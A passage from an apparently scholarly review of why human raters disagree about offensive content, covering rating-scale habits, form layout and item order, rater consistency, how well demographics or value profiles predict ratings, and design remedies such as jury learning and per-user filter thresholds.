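B looks half a point stricter, a larger gap than the 0.39 points between the strictest and most lenient regions in Davani and colleagues' study. If the dataset had 10 harmless and 60 extreme comments instead, B would look half a point more lenient (2.5 against A's 3.0). If a developer counts any rating above 0 as "unsafe", people in A flag 40 of the original comments and people in B flag all 100.

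Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, reanalysed a 45-country study from outside AI. The study had found that people reported more intense experiences of love as their country's development increased, but only up to a point. When the model allowed for national differences in the use of extreme answers, the estimate for this curve weakened from −0.06 to −0.04, and its 95% interval now included zero. The curve may still exist, but these ratings are no longer good evidence for it.

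Comparing each rating with the same person's other ratings can reveal this kind of problem. If a researcher subtracts each person's average and divides by the spread of that person's ratings, A and B in the example get identical scores. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) made this adjustment because its Japanese participants gave higher ratings overall than the two other groups but used the ends of the scale less. The adjustment removed the difference in overall level between groups and kept the pattern of high and low ratings within each group. But if people in B truly found everything more offensive, the adjustment would remove that difference too.

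Anchoring items can help with this. They are items that everyone rates, preferably ones that the groups have no reason to disagree about. If people in B give a plainly harmless sentence a 1 and people in A give it a 0, the difference is probably a habit. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has a set of 70 reference comments with more than 200 ratings each. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, describe the Rasch model behind its scores, which gives the odds of choosing answer *k* over the next milder one:

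log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ

- *θ* is how hateful the comment is.
- *δ* is how hateful a comment has to be for people to agree with the survey question. It is higher for a question about genocide than for one about disrespect.
- *α* is how high this rater sets the bar.
- *τ*ₖ is the size of the step up to answer *k*.

The reference comments link raters who otherwise saw different material, so researchers can compare how strict they are. But the steps *τ*ₖ are the same for all raters, so the model corrects for raters who are lenient throughout but not for those who avoid the ends of the scale. Ulitzsch and colleagues' model lets the steps differ between countries. If A and B really disagree about the reference comments, the correction will remove that disagreement as if it were a rating habit.

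Davani and colleagues included five harmless test sentences, which gave a rough check on how people used the scale. The researchers dropped anyone who rated one of these above the lowest point, so people who never choose the lowest number can't explain the regional differences. A preference for the middle of the scale doesn't easily explain the low ratings in China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam either. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) cites evidence that East Asians use the middle of a scale more than North Americans do. Most ratings in Davani and colleagues' study were near the bottom, so that habit should have raised East Asian averages and may have hidden part of the difference.

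Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, tried to separate how raters used the scale from how harmful they judged the images in DIVE, the dataset of AI-generated images. They measured how closely each group's ratings followed the judgements of trained experts and those of all the other raters. Of all the ethnic groups, Black raters gave ratings that followed the other raters' judgements least closely, but their ratings did not follow the experts' judgements least closely. A difference in how Black raters used the scale should have affected both comparisons, because both used the same ratings from them. Black raters therefore probably disagreed with other raters about which images were harmful, not just about which number to choose.

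The result for Latino and East Asian raters is less clear. They separated the images that experts called unsafe from the rest about as well as other groups did, but each step up in their ratings was a weaker sign that an expert would call the image unsafe. This could still come from how they use the scale, because the measure also depends on how evenly a group spreads its ratings.

### The layout of the form and the order of items

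*Annotation Sensitivity* reports an experiment in which the form was the only planned difference. The researchers randomly assigned 917 Americans to five versions of a task and collected three ratings of each of 3,000 tweets per version. Everyone judged both whether a tweet was offensive and whether it was hate speech:

| Version | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
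| For each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| For each tweet, offensiveness first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensiveness | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensiveness for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The layout moved the results by up to seven percentage points. If a quarter of the variation came from stable differences between raters, as in POPQUORN, the largest gap in each column would be about 2.7 standard errors. The effect of swapping the order of the two questions for each tweet is much less certain. The paper reports the drop in hate speech labels from 29.6% to 28.2% as highly significant, but on the same assumption it is about half a standard error. The paper also cites an earlier experiment that found a larger effect: people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

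If Americans used a one-screen form and Britons used one split across screens, a researcher comparing their ratings could easily mistake the effect of the layout for a national difference.

Earlier items also affect how raters score later ones. In three datasets, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found that an item could push the next rating up or down (*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*). One rater for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they gave lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts. This effect mostly adds noise when everyone gets a random order, but it can create a group difference if one group happens to see a harsher run of comments.

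Uneven assignment can also produce a false difference, as it did for the Hindu raters who happened to receive more comments full of slang and non-Latin characters. This is especially likely with small groups. The version of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus that Maurer and colleagues analysed has 17,693 ratings by 1,385 people, or about 13 each. If 1% of those people were Hindu, the results for Hindus would rest on about 14 people and 180 ratings, and a few unusual batches of comments could determine them. None of the four datasets in the analysis records which batch a rater received, so this is hard to check afterwards.

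### English, online panels and pay

Davani and colleagues used English comments and fluent readers, which may have made their national samples more alike but could also create differences. A fluent reader in Vietnam may still miss an English idiom and so seem more tolerant of an insult. The researchers recorded social status partly because it may be related to English skills, and controlling for it hardly changed the regional differences (*F* = 32.42 with the control, 31.48 without). But status is a poor measure of fluency, and the study can't show how people who don't read English would judge similar comments in their own language.

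Translating the form brings other problems. In the study of the translated empathy scale, Chinese and English ratings matched for scenarios where a technology showed empathy but differed where it didn't. A bad translation would probably have shifted all the ratings. Reluctance among Chinese participants to give very low ratings would explain the pattern better, but the two groups were also recruited through different channels, which could have affected the results.

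Samples can differ between countries even when a study uses one platform everywhere, as Davani and colleagues did. Of their Ghanaian participants, 74% were aged 18 to 30, compared with 13% of the Japanese participants. Controlling for age made little difference to the regional gaps, but online panels may also differ in ways that nobody recorded.

Low pay may also encourage people to rush, and if one group rushes more than others, its ratings may differ for that reason. Kumar and colleagues paid $1 for a task that took a median of 13 minutes, or about $4.60 an hour, when the US federal minimum wage was $7.25. Davani and colleagues paid at least the local minimum wage. Neither study varied pay to test its effect on ratings. Kumar and colleagues also admitted only workers whose previous employers had approved at least 95% of their work. If employers reject answers that depart from the majority,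 this rule screens out dissenters.

### The same rater two weeks later

Comparisons between groups are easiest to interpret when each person has a settled view. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 Americans judge whether 50 texts were offensive, then judge them again two weeks later. People repeated their own answer 74.4% of the time, only slightly more often than two different people agreed (68.3%). The sample was small. The researchers also chose texts that had divided earlier raters, so people are probably more consistent about ordinary comments.

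Some of this inconsistency may depend on what a person has in mind that day, since Munir and colleagues found that harm ratings rose when they had people talk about their own lives before rating.

Suppose each person has a usual answer and departs from it at random. A consistency of 74.4% then means that about 15% of answers are departures (0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.745). These departures make real group differences look smaller. If 40% of one group and 20% of another would usually call a comment offensive, the recorded shares would be 43% and 29%, so the gap would shrink from 20 points to 14.

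Inconsistency can also create a gap if one group is less consistent than the other. For example, 20% of each group might usually call the comment offensive. If one group departs from its usual answers 15% of the time and the other 5%, the recorded shares calling it offensive would be 29% and 23%.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that checking whether people repeat their own answers would also help explain disagreement. People who disagree with one another but answer consistently probably hold different views, while people who also contradict themselves may be facing an ambiguous text. By this measure, people held stable but differing views on 18% of the texts in the offensiveness task, and another 30% of the texts were ambiguous or difficult. But the measure did not match the judgements of experts who read the items and classed them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The experts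 also agreed little with one another on the offensiveness texts (a kappa of 0.26).

Researchers rarely check how consistent raters are with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported this.

### Which group differences hold up

The rating form is an unlikely cause when a group is stricter than others about some items and more lenient about equally severe ones. A general habit, such as choosing high numbers, would push all of the group's ratings in the same direction. Such a habit is unlikely to explain why, in Sachdeva and colleagues' hate speech study, Black raters were more severe about comments targeting Black people than about equally hateful comments targeting white people, while white raters were not. It is also unlikely to explain Wiegand and colleagues' finding that only Christians tended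 to object to sentences about gambling and only liberals to sentences about private prisons. The disagreement between Black raters and others over AI-generated images also seems to reflect more than how each group uses the scale.

The regional differences in offensiveness ratings remain when raters get a short definition, when every region rates the same comments, and after controlling for age and status. Nobody has shown that they would remain after fully correcting for differences in how people use the rating scale, or when people rate comments in their own languages.

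Kumar and colleagues found that religious people, LGBTQ+ people and targets of online abuse give stricter ratings, but this finding is less secure. Participants received random comments, so these groups probably did not see more toxic ones, but a habit of choosing higher numbers could produce the same result. Mishra and colleagues analysed these ratings and found that a higher score from religious or LGBTQ+ raters was a weaker sign that other people found the comment toxic. These raters may object to different comments, or they may choose high numbers more freely.

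People's habits in using rating scales have little effect when they choose between two chatbot answers, so these habits can't easily explain why older and younger people prefer different models. The preferences could still differ because the two age groups asked about different things.

The effect of raters' inconsistency on almost all of these differences is unknown. Maurer and colleagues accounted for both raters and items, but they say their analysis left out item order, the layout of the form and raters' consistency with themselves, among other things. A researcher could test consistency by asking the same people to rate the same items again after two weeks and checking whether some groups change their answers more than others.

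## How well group, values and past ratings predict a person's judgement

A difference between groups may not help predict how a particular person will rate something, even when the rating form didn't cause the difference. To test whether it helps, researchers train a model to predict ratings from the text alone, then add a fact about the rater and see whether the predictions improve. If being a woman or being sixty strongly shapes what a person finds offensive, adding that fact should improve the model's predictions for people whose ratings weren't in its training data.

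Predicting the judgements of new people is a harder test than finding a significant effect in a regression, because neither a chance pattern nor a tiny effect improves those predictions much.

Even when rater traits do affect ratings, knowing them improves predictions only slightly. If the traits explain a share *s* of the variation between ratings of the same item, knowing them multiplies the typical error by √(1 − *s*). In POPQUORN that share was about 4%, so perfect use of the traits would reduce the error by only 2%. For the 2012 presidential vote, where the share was 72%, the reduction would be 47%.

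### Traits that work as name tags

In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether knowing a rater's demographic group helps predict their ratings, using 5,002 of the raters from Kumar and colleagues' survey of online comments. Their model had a shared part that processed the comment and a separate layer for each rater, trained on that person's own ratings (about 22 each, some held back for testing). They then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people between these groups at random.

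Adding people's real groups to the model improved its predictions no more than adding random groups. For women's ratings, the model scored 62.23 out of 100 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones. But the model already had a layer for each person, and whatever a woman shares with other women also affects her own past ratings. The experiment therefore tested whether group membership improves predictions when a person's past ratings are already known, not whether it helps when nothing else is known about them.

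In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict how individual people rated texts. They gave it either the text alone or the text plus the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number for the rater, or both. They used 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people from five datasets, in which Americans judged the intimacy or sentiment of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, or the safety of chatbot conversations.

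The traits improved predictions on all five tasks when the test used new texts but raters from the training data. The identifying number improved them much more, and adding the traits to it made no substantial difference. Neither helped noticeably when the test used raters who were not in the training data. The number couldn't have helped with new raters, but the traits should have if the model had learned how age or race relates to ratings.

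Traits seem to have helped because unusual combinations identified individual raters. In the offensiveness data, 17 raters were white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree. If he tends to give high offensiveness ratings, a model can learn to predict high ratings for his combination of traits without learning anything about Black people, men or age. When Orlikowski and colleagues tested this explanation, traits improved predictions most for raters with unique combinations and did not consistently improve them for raters with common ones.

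The researchers acknowledge that people with rare combinations of demographic traits may also have had unusual lives. For example, a woman who got a graduate degree when few women did may have had experiences that affect her ratings. The data can't rule this out, because when a combination occurs only once, there is no other rater with the same combination to compare.

The model may also have had too few people to learn from. It trained on 183 raters for offensiveness and 86 for safety. The full set of 262 POPQUORN raters was too small to show whether Black and Asian Americans differ on average, so a model could hardly learn the difference from 183 of them. The traits didn't help on the sentiment task either, even with 1,036 raters in training, but the ten most common combinations of traits in that task all belonged to white people aged 50 or over.

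### Usable information

Counting correct guesses can miss a real group difference. If 40% of immigrants and 30% of everyone else would call a comment offensive, the best guess for every rater is "not offensive", and knowing who is an immigrant doesn't change that guess.

Sorensen and colleagues used a more sensitive measure. Their models give a probability to each possible rating, and the penalty for a prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the rating that the person actually chose. The *usable information* in a fact about the rater is the drop in the average penalty when the model has that fact:

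usable information = average of −log *p*(rating | text) − average of −log *p*(rating | text, fact)

The word "usable" matters, because a better model might get more out of the same fact.

In the invented example of the forum comment about new families, immigrants are a fifth of the population, and 80% of them find the comment offensive, compared with 10% of everyone else. With logarithms to base 2, a model's lowest possible average penalty is 0.80 bits without information about the rater and 0.52 bits if its input includes whether the rater is an immigrant. This information therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.28 bits, or about a third. For the comment that 40% of immigrants and 30% of everyone else find offensive, the reduction is 0.005 bits, or less than 1%.

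Sorensen and colleagues trained models on half of the raters in each dataset and tested them on the other half. They compared how well the models predicted a rater's judgements from demographic traits, a sample of the rater's earlier ratings, or a *value profile* (a written description of the rater's values). Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote the profiles from those earlier ratings.

In the four larger datasets, past ratings carried the most usable information, and the value profiles kept more than 70% of it. One of the four uses some 4,500 written values, rights and duties as raters instead of people. Demographic traits generally added little, and the gain was not significant. The exception was OpinionQA, a survey of Americans' opinions, where traits predicted answers better than the profiles did. Those traits included political affiliation, so this result mostly shows that people's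 politics predict their political opinions.

### A description is not a cause

The profiles were derived from ratings, so they may only describe a person's behaviour, and their success doesn't establish that values drive ratings. A model that turns ten lenient ratings into the phrase "High tolerance for offensive language" has summarised the ratings without explaining why the rater is lenient. She may value free speech, have seen much worse, or avoid high numbers.

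Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters in DICES, the chatbot safety dataset, into groups that shared a profile. Just two groups preserved 60% of the usable information in the dataset. One profile described tolerance and a narrow idea of toxicity, and the other described strong reactions and sensitivity to harm, so the split is roughly between lenient and strict raters. The two groups predicted ratings better than the rater's country did. When they used four groups, each contained a similar mix of demographic traits.

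Values measured separately from ratings have predicted people's judgements much less well. In the 21-country study of offensiveness, a person's score for care explained at most about 1% of the variation. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that much of a profile's predictive power comes from strictness and habit. A fairer test would have people describe their own values before they rate anything.

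Sorensen and colleagues checked that the wording of the profiles affected the predictions. Given two profiles and two sets of predictions, a language model matched them correctly 80–96% of the time. So a profile about individual liberty changes the predictions as a reader would expect, but the rater it describes may not hold that value.

People's inconsistency also limits how accurate these predictions can be. In the small study that repeated its questions after two weeks, people seemed to depart from their usual answer about 15% of the time, so a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would still be wrong that often.

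### When traits do help

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, reached a more favourable result with Kumar and colleagues' data. They predicted ratings from 0 to 4 and measured the average error:

| Information given with the comment | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| An identifying number | 0.92 |
| Demographic traits | 0.79 |
| Answers about online habits, experiences and opinions | 0.79 |
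| Traits and answers | 0.69 |

Fleisig and colleagues held out comments rather than people, so nearly all the raters in the test had also appeared in training. Fewer than 9% of the full sets of traits and answers belonged to more than one rater, so the model could easily have used them to identify individuals. If it did, adding each rater's identifying number should have helped too, but Fleisig's team suggests that their language model makes poor use of arbitrary numbers. They point out that an earlier system with a different design had an error of 0.81 on the same data with traits alone and 0.61 with traits and identifiers.

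One of their results is harder to explain this way. A model given only a rater's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem did as well as one given all the demographic traits (both had an error of 0.79). Going by the published average and spread of group sizes, a typical rater shared these three answers with more than 600 others, so the answers could not identify anyone. But the researchers chose this combination because it performed best. The models' errors also seem to vary a good deal between training runs, which makes a gain of 0.09 less convincing. A model given only gender had an error of 1.0, worse than a model with no information about the rater, even though it could have learned to ignore gender.

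Wan and colleagues predicted how much raters would disagree about a post. Their model scored 66.0 from the text alone and 85.6 when they added one rater's traits, but only 65.4 when they listed the traits of all the post's raters. The full list includes everything in the single description, so the extra 20 points can't come from demographic information. They more likely arose because adding one rater at a time turned each post into three examples with the same correct answer. If copies of a post ended up in both the training and the test data, the model could have memorised the answer.

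Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, made a cleaner comparison. For the Measuring Hate Speech corpus they held out both comments and raters. For POPQUORN they held out only comments, because it has too few raters. The scores below give the chance, in per cent, that a model ranks a "hateful" or "offensive" rating above one that is not, so 50 is guesswork:

| Model | New raters (hate speech): text only | With traits | Known raters (POPQUORN): text only | With traits |
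|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 85.50 | 86.10 | 61.44 | 68.97 |
| Llama 3.2 | 87.05 | 87.54 | 66.18 | 68.61 |
| BERTweet | 87.07 | 87.22 | 71.55 | 73.94 |

Traits helped these models much more with raters they had seen in training than with new ones, as we would expect if the models used traits to identify individual raters. Cai and Zafarani offer another explanation. POPQUORN has far fewer comments to learn from, and its creators favoured comments that divide people, so predictions from the text alone are poor and traits have more room to improve them. Both explanations may be right.

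To find out when traits help with new people, Cai and Zafarani split the hate speech data at random 1,400 times. Gains were most common when raters had largely agreed about the training comments and disagreed about the test comments. In one favourable case, the score was 64.73 from the text alone, 64.54 with shuffled traits and 66.01 with real ones. They then built a model that relies on traits mainly when the prediction from the text is uncertain. This helped with disputed comments but could make predictions worse for comments on which everyone agreed. They also took pairs of raters who had given opposite answers to the same comment and had the model predict which one had said yes. Real traits did better than shuffled ones on this test, where the text can't help because it is the same for both raters.

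Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, also report their best results on datasets with much disagreement. Their model sends each prediction through specialised parts chosen partly by the rater's traits. It also learns about each rater individually. Depending on the dataset, 40% to 92% of raters appeared in both the training and test data. The model did best on the dataset with the lowest overlap, so familiarity with the raters can't fully explain its results. But the competing models differed in design as well as in their use of traits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of traits.

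Traits might be most useful when an item concerns the rater's own group. Orlikowski and colleagues expected this in 2023, and it would fit the earlier evidence on lynching jokes and insults to Black people. Suppose that one comment in fifty is like the one about new families, and that immigrants and others judge the remaining 49 alike. Knowing who is an immigrant then gives an average of 0.28 / 50 ≈ 0.006 bits of information per comment. A test on all fifty would find almost no effect, even though the effect on that one comment is large.

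In the only direct comparison here, by Fleisig and colleagues, using raters' traits and survey answers reduced the prediction error by 18% for raters who belonged to the group a comment targeted, compared with 22% for raters in general. This doesn't support the idea that such information helps more when a comment targets the rater's own group. However, the model had less data on targeted raters, and the program that identified the targeted groups got the full list right for 58 of the 100 comments checked.

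### Individuals and averages

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, argue that tests on individuals hide what traits can do. In this study, language models predicted each rater's yes-or-no judgement in D3CODE, DICES and POPQUORN. The researchers then averaged the predictions for each group and for everyone who rated an item. These are the results for models without special training, where the versions with traits also had to reason about how a rater's background might matter:

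| | Without traits | With traits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for individual raters | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| Squared error for group averages | 0.263 | 0.235 |
| Squared error for the average of all raters | 0.191 | 0.128 |

Their explanation is that averaging removes personal quirks. When a model predicts the average of *n* raters, the expected squared error is the model's own error plus *σ*²/*n*, where *σ*² is the variance due to quirks. If *σ*² is 0.21 and traits reduce the model's own error from 0.02 to 0.01, the expected squared error for a single rater falls from 0.23 to 0.22, or about 4%. For the average of 32 raters, about the number per item in D3CODE, it falls from 0.027 to 0.017, or more than a third.

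The argument is sound, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gain in the last row. A model that isn't told raters' traits gives the same answer for every rater of an item, so its average is always 0 or 1, while the true average is usually in between. Describing the raters differently makes the answers vary, which moves the average away from 0 or 1. That could reduce the error even if the descriptions were false. Wang and colleagues also had the models estimate directly what share of people would object. Without any traits, those estimates had an error of 0.065, about half the error of the averaged predictions with traits. Repeating the test with shuffled traits would show how much of the gain depends on matching the traits to the right raters.

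There is better evidence of a small real effect in the models' predictions about which groups are stricter, which matched the data better when the models reasoned about raters' backgrounds. For one comment on a historically sensitive subject, a model correctly predicted that a Japanese rater would object, even though most people didn't and Japanese raters are usually more lenient. Across many items, models without special training beat chance at spotting such exceptions by less than four percentage points.

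### What a failed prediction can show

Poor prediction counts against the idea that most members of a group judge alike. It also means that a developer can't replace a person's judgement with a description of their age, gender and ethnicity. It doesn't show that group membership has no effect, because the effect may appear on only a few items, or raise some people's ratings and lower others'.

Even a strong influence may be hard to detect this way. Racist beliefs were among the strongest correlates of ratings of anti-Black posts, but their correlation with a single rating would be only about −0.32. They would explain about 10% of the variation, so knowing a rater's score for racist beliefs would reduce the typical error in predicting a rating by about 5%.

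Past ratings can predict future ones without showing what causes them. They predict well because whatever produced them still affects the rater, whether that is a moral conviction, a history of harassment or a habit of choosing low numbers. Experiments are better at separating these causes. For example, harm ratings rose after raters talked about their own lives, which is evidence that the conversation affected their judgement, even though knowing who had it would hardly help to predict any single rating.

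None of these prediction studies gave a model its raters' answers to a questionnaire on moral values or prejudice and then tested it on new people, so measured beliefs might predict strangers' ratings better than age and gender do. There is a hint of this in Jiang and colleagues' study of sexist posts, where researchers trained language models on information about the raters. Orlikowski and colleagues report that attitudes related to the task mattered more there than demographic traits, but the models had only 600 training examples.

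## What a designer can do with each cause

Two disputes can look identical in a dataset but need different remedies. A three-to-two split over a comment might disappear once raters see the message it replied to, or it might remain however much information they get. A designer has to find out why the raters disagree before choosing a remedy, usually by asking them a second question.

### One comment, four causes

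Suppose three of five raters say "Funny how quiet this street was before the new families moved in" is not offensive, and two say it is. Four different causes could produce these votes.

The comment may have been a reply. If the previous message was "Did anyone else hear babies crying at five this morning?", the designer can show it to all five raters and ask again. If the two then change their answers, they were missing a fact. The finished filter needs the same context, because a filter that processes only the comment will learn from the new ratings that this wording is harmless wherever it appears.

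The two raters may instead know something about the phrase, perhaps because they once received leaflets with the same wording shortly before a petition against immigrant tenants. The designer can recruit people with this kind of experience, ask them what the phrase implies, and tell the other raters. This burdens some raters more than others. Munir and colleagues used a guided conversation to bring raters' experience to mind. It lengthened the median session from 44 to 51 minutes, and several participants disclosed discrimination or an insecure immigration status. The researchers also warn that anyone who can reliably shift harm ratings could use the method to produce the ratings they want.

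Or all five raters may think the comment is about immigrants and will hurt them, but three think residents should be free to complain. More facts won't settle this disagreement. The designer can write a rule, for example that the forum removes calls for action against a group but not complaints about its arrival. Or the designer can let each user choose whether to hide such comments.

Finally, all five may find the comment slightly offensive, but if the form offers only "yes" and "no", three may answer "no" and two "yes". A five-point scale would show that they agree.

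It makes sense to check the form first, because a bad form can imitate any of the other causes. A conflict of values should come last, since it is hard to recognise until raters agree about the facts. The table adds the other causes of disagreement:

| Cause | Sign | Remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Raters change their answers when they get it | Supply the context | The filter may not have it |
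| Relevant experience | People with the experience see an implication that others see only when told | Recruit and ask those people | A few people have to speak for a varied group |
| Conflicting values | Raters agree about the meaning and the harm but not the verdict | State a rule or let users choose | The rule's author imposes their own values |
| National norms | Raters disagree about what would offend most people in their own countries | Use local raters for local decisions | Local minorities lose the vote |
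| Prejudice or party loyalty | The verdict changes when the group or party in the item does | Have raters apply one standard to matched items | People disagree about what counts as prejudice |
| Different needs | People want different answers to the same request | Ask what the user wants | The assistant guesses from a stereotype |
| Different estimates of danger | Raters disagree about how many users would misuse an answer | Supply evidence about misuse | Good evidence is scarce |
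| A faulty form | Answers shift with the wording, scale or order | Fix the form and ask again | The new form hides real disagreement |

Most of the designs that researchers have tested skip this diagnosis and go straight to a remedy.

### Filling the seats of a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, give developers direct control over whose ratings decide. The method imitates a jury of people who have already rated other comments:

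1. The developer fills twelve seats by trait, such as six women and six men, or more specific combinations such as Black women.
2. A model predicts how each rater in the dataset would rate a new comment. It works like a film recommender, using the text, the rater's groups and that person's own past ratings.
3. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description and averages the predicted ratings in each.
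4. The median of these averages becomes the verdict, so a few unusual juries can't change it.

The developer can also change the jury's makeup to suit the subject, for example by adding women when a comment is about women. Another function finds the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its verdict.

The number of jury seats a group gets can strongly affect the verdict. Suppose again that 80% of immigrants and 10% of everyone else find the forum comment offensive, and that a verdict of "offensive" needs seven votes out of twelve. A jury with two immigrants, roughly their share of the population, would almost never reach that verdict. A jury with six would reach it 17% of the time, one with seven 38%, and one with eight 61%. A designer who gives immigrants eight seats instead of seven therefore makes "offensive" the more likely verdict.

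Gordon and colleagues trained their jury model on ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected. On a scale from 0 to 4, its average error for individual raters was 0.61, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier and 0.81 for a version given raters' groups but not who they were. The ordinary classifier's error was much higher for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), while the jury model's error was about the same for both (0.65 and 0.62).

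The researchers then had moderators of online communities design juries, and analysed 16 of these juries. Their share of non-white members was 2.9 times that of the original rater pool. On average, their verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on 13.6% of comments, mostly those on which the original raters had disagreed more than usual.

Some of those changes must come from the new model rather than the new juries. Even when both models predicted the average rating of the ten people who had rated a comment, the jury model had an error of 0.27 and the classifier 0.41. A fairer comparison would use the same model twice, once with the moderators' juries and once with a jury that matched the original pool.

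A simpler approach is to train a filter only on the ratings of people a post is about (the in-group). Suvarna and colleagues trained the same language model on three versions of their ratings and tested how well it predicted in-group raters' judgements of 669 new posts. It was right 75.2% of the time when trained on in-group ratings, 74.9% with both groups' ratings combined, and 72.3% with out-group ratings. The first two results differ by two posts. Without this training, the model scored 64.3%, so training on out-group ratings alone produced most of the improvement.

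### Training a chatbot on one group's ratings

The choice of raters can also change how a chatbot writes. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to gender-related questions from a chatbot without safety training. Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did. Conservative participants rated them as more emotionally aware than liberal participants did, and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than white participants did.

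The researchers then trained seven models on equal amounts of feedback from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored nearly 0.05 points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white participants' ratings outscored those trained on Black participants' ratings by a similar amount.

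Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, gave these scores. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but it applied one standard to all the answers. Black and white participants had already disagreed about which answers were emotionally aware, so a lower score from GPT-4o-mini doesn't show that Black users would find the answers less sensitive. Researchers would have to ask Black users to find that out.

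How the researchers combined the ratings had a larger effect than whose ratings they used:

| Ratings used for training | Approximate number of labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | At most 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 260 | −0.039 |

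Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal and that developers should preserve it. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because averaging hides who disagreed but worked almost as well as keeping every rating, with a third as many labels. Majority voting may have done badly because three people using a five-point scale often give three different answers, which leaves no majority. Unanimous answers may have given poor results because there were so few of them.

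Five-point ratings also reduced toxicity more than yes-or-no ratings did, by 0.242 compared with 0.198. But everyone used the same five-point form, and the researchers made the yes-or-no version by merging answers and dropping the neutral ones. The comparison therefore measures the effect of discarding detail, not how people would respond to a different form.

Training on toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, but adding ratings of emotional awareness cut the reduction to 0.159. Emotional awareness then rose by 0.084 instead of 0.068, a difference that could easily be chance. The two goals can conflict because raters also called about a fifth of the emotionally aware answers toxic.

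### A threshold for each user

When people disagree only about the threshold, a designer can let them set it themselves. Perspective API gives each comment a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and a site or user can hide everything above a chosen threshold. Kumar and colleagues tested how much a separate threshold for each person would help.

They looked for the threshold with the highest F1 score. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of hidden comments that the person did not want to see, with recall *R*, the share of unwanted comments that the filter hides:

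F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The filter's decisions matched people's wishes 37% of the time with one threshold for everybody, and 68% of the time on average with personal thresholds. Kumar and colleagues report this as an 86% improvement. They give a 22% improvement in their introduction for thresholds tuned to demographic groups, but their detailed results range from a 2.7% loss for race to a 20.6% gain for age.

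The 86% figure exaggerates the benefit, because 37% is a very poor starting point. F1 ignores comments correctly left up, so maximising it produced a common threshold that hid far too many comments. The published figures imply that a filter that hid nothing would have been correct about 60% of the time.

The personal thresholds also had an unfair advantage. Most people rated only about 20 comments, and Kumar and colleagues appear to have chosen and tested each threshold on the same ratings. If someone wanted nothing hidden, the researchers set that person's threshold to the maximum, which guaranteed a perfect score. A single threshold shared by thousands of people can't fit each person's quirks this way. Choosing each personal threshold from half of a person's ratings and testing it on the other half would be fairer.

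A threshold makes a filter stricter or more lenient, but even an ideal one can't change how the tool ranks comments. Perspective API scored "holy shit, you are perfect!" at 0.83, although every rater found it harmless. Anyone who raised their threshold to see this compliment would also see every real insult that scored lower. Of the 100 comments whose harm the tool most underestimated, 39 were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people.

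### Asking about values instead of guessing them

When users disagree about what should be hidden, not just how much, each user has to tell the system what matters to them. Sorensen and colleagues had a language model infer written descriptions of raters' values from their past ratings, and these descriptions predicted later ratings fairly well. A designer could let users write or correct such a description, for example to ask for blunt advice and no moral commentary.

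Guessing a person's values from their background is more convenient than asking them, but less reliable. *DVMap* (2026) describes a model trained to predict people's answers to the World Values Survey from their demographic traits. The training data came from people whose answers matched those of others with identical traits, which should make the pattern as clear as possible. On new combinations of traits, the model still got only 48.6% of answers right, compared with 45.1% for DeepSeek-v3.2, a general-purpose model. How good that is depends on how many options each question had, but a designer who can ask users directly has little reason to rely on these predictions.

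A system that predicts people's views from their traits also risks stereotyping them. If it gives every immigrant a strict filter, it will hide the comment about new families from the 20% of immigrants who don't mind it. Gordon and colleagues try to limit this by modelling individual raters and showing developers how much members of a group disagree. Their software also won't fill a seat if the dataset has too few matching people.

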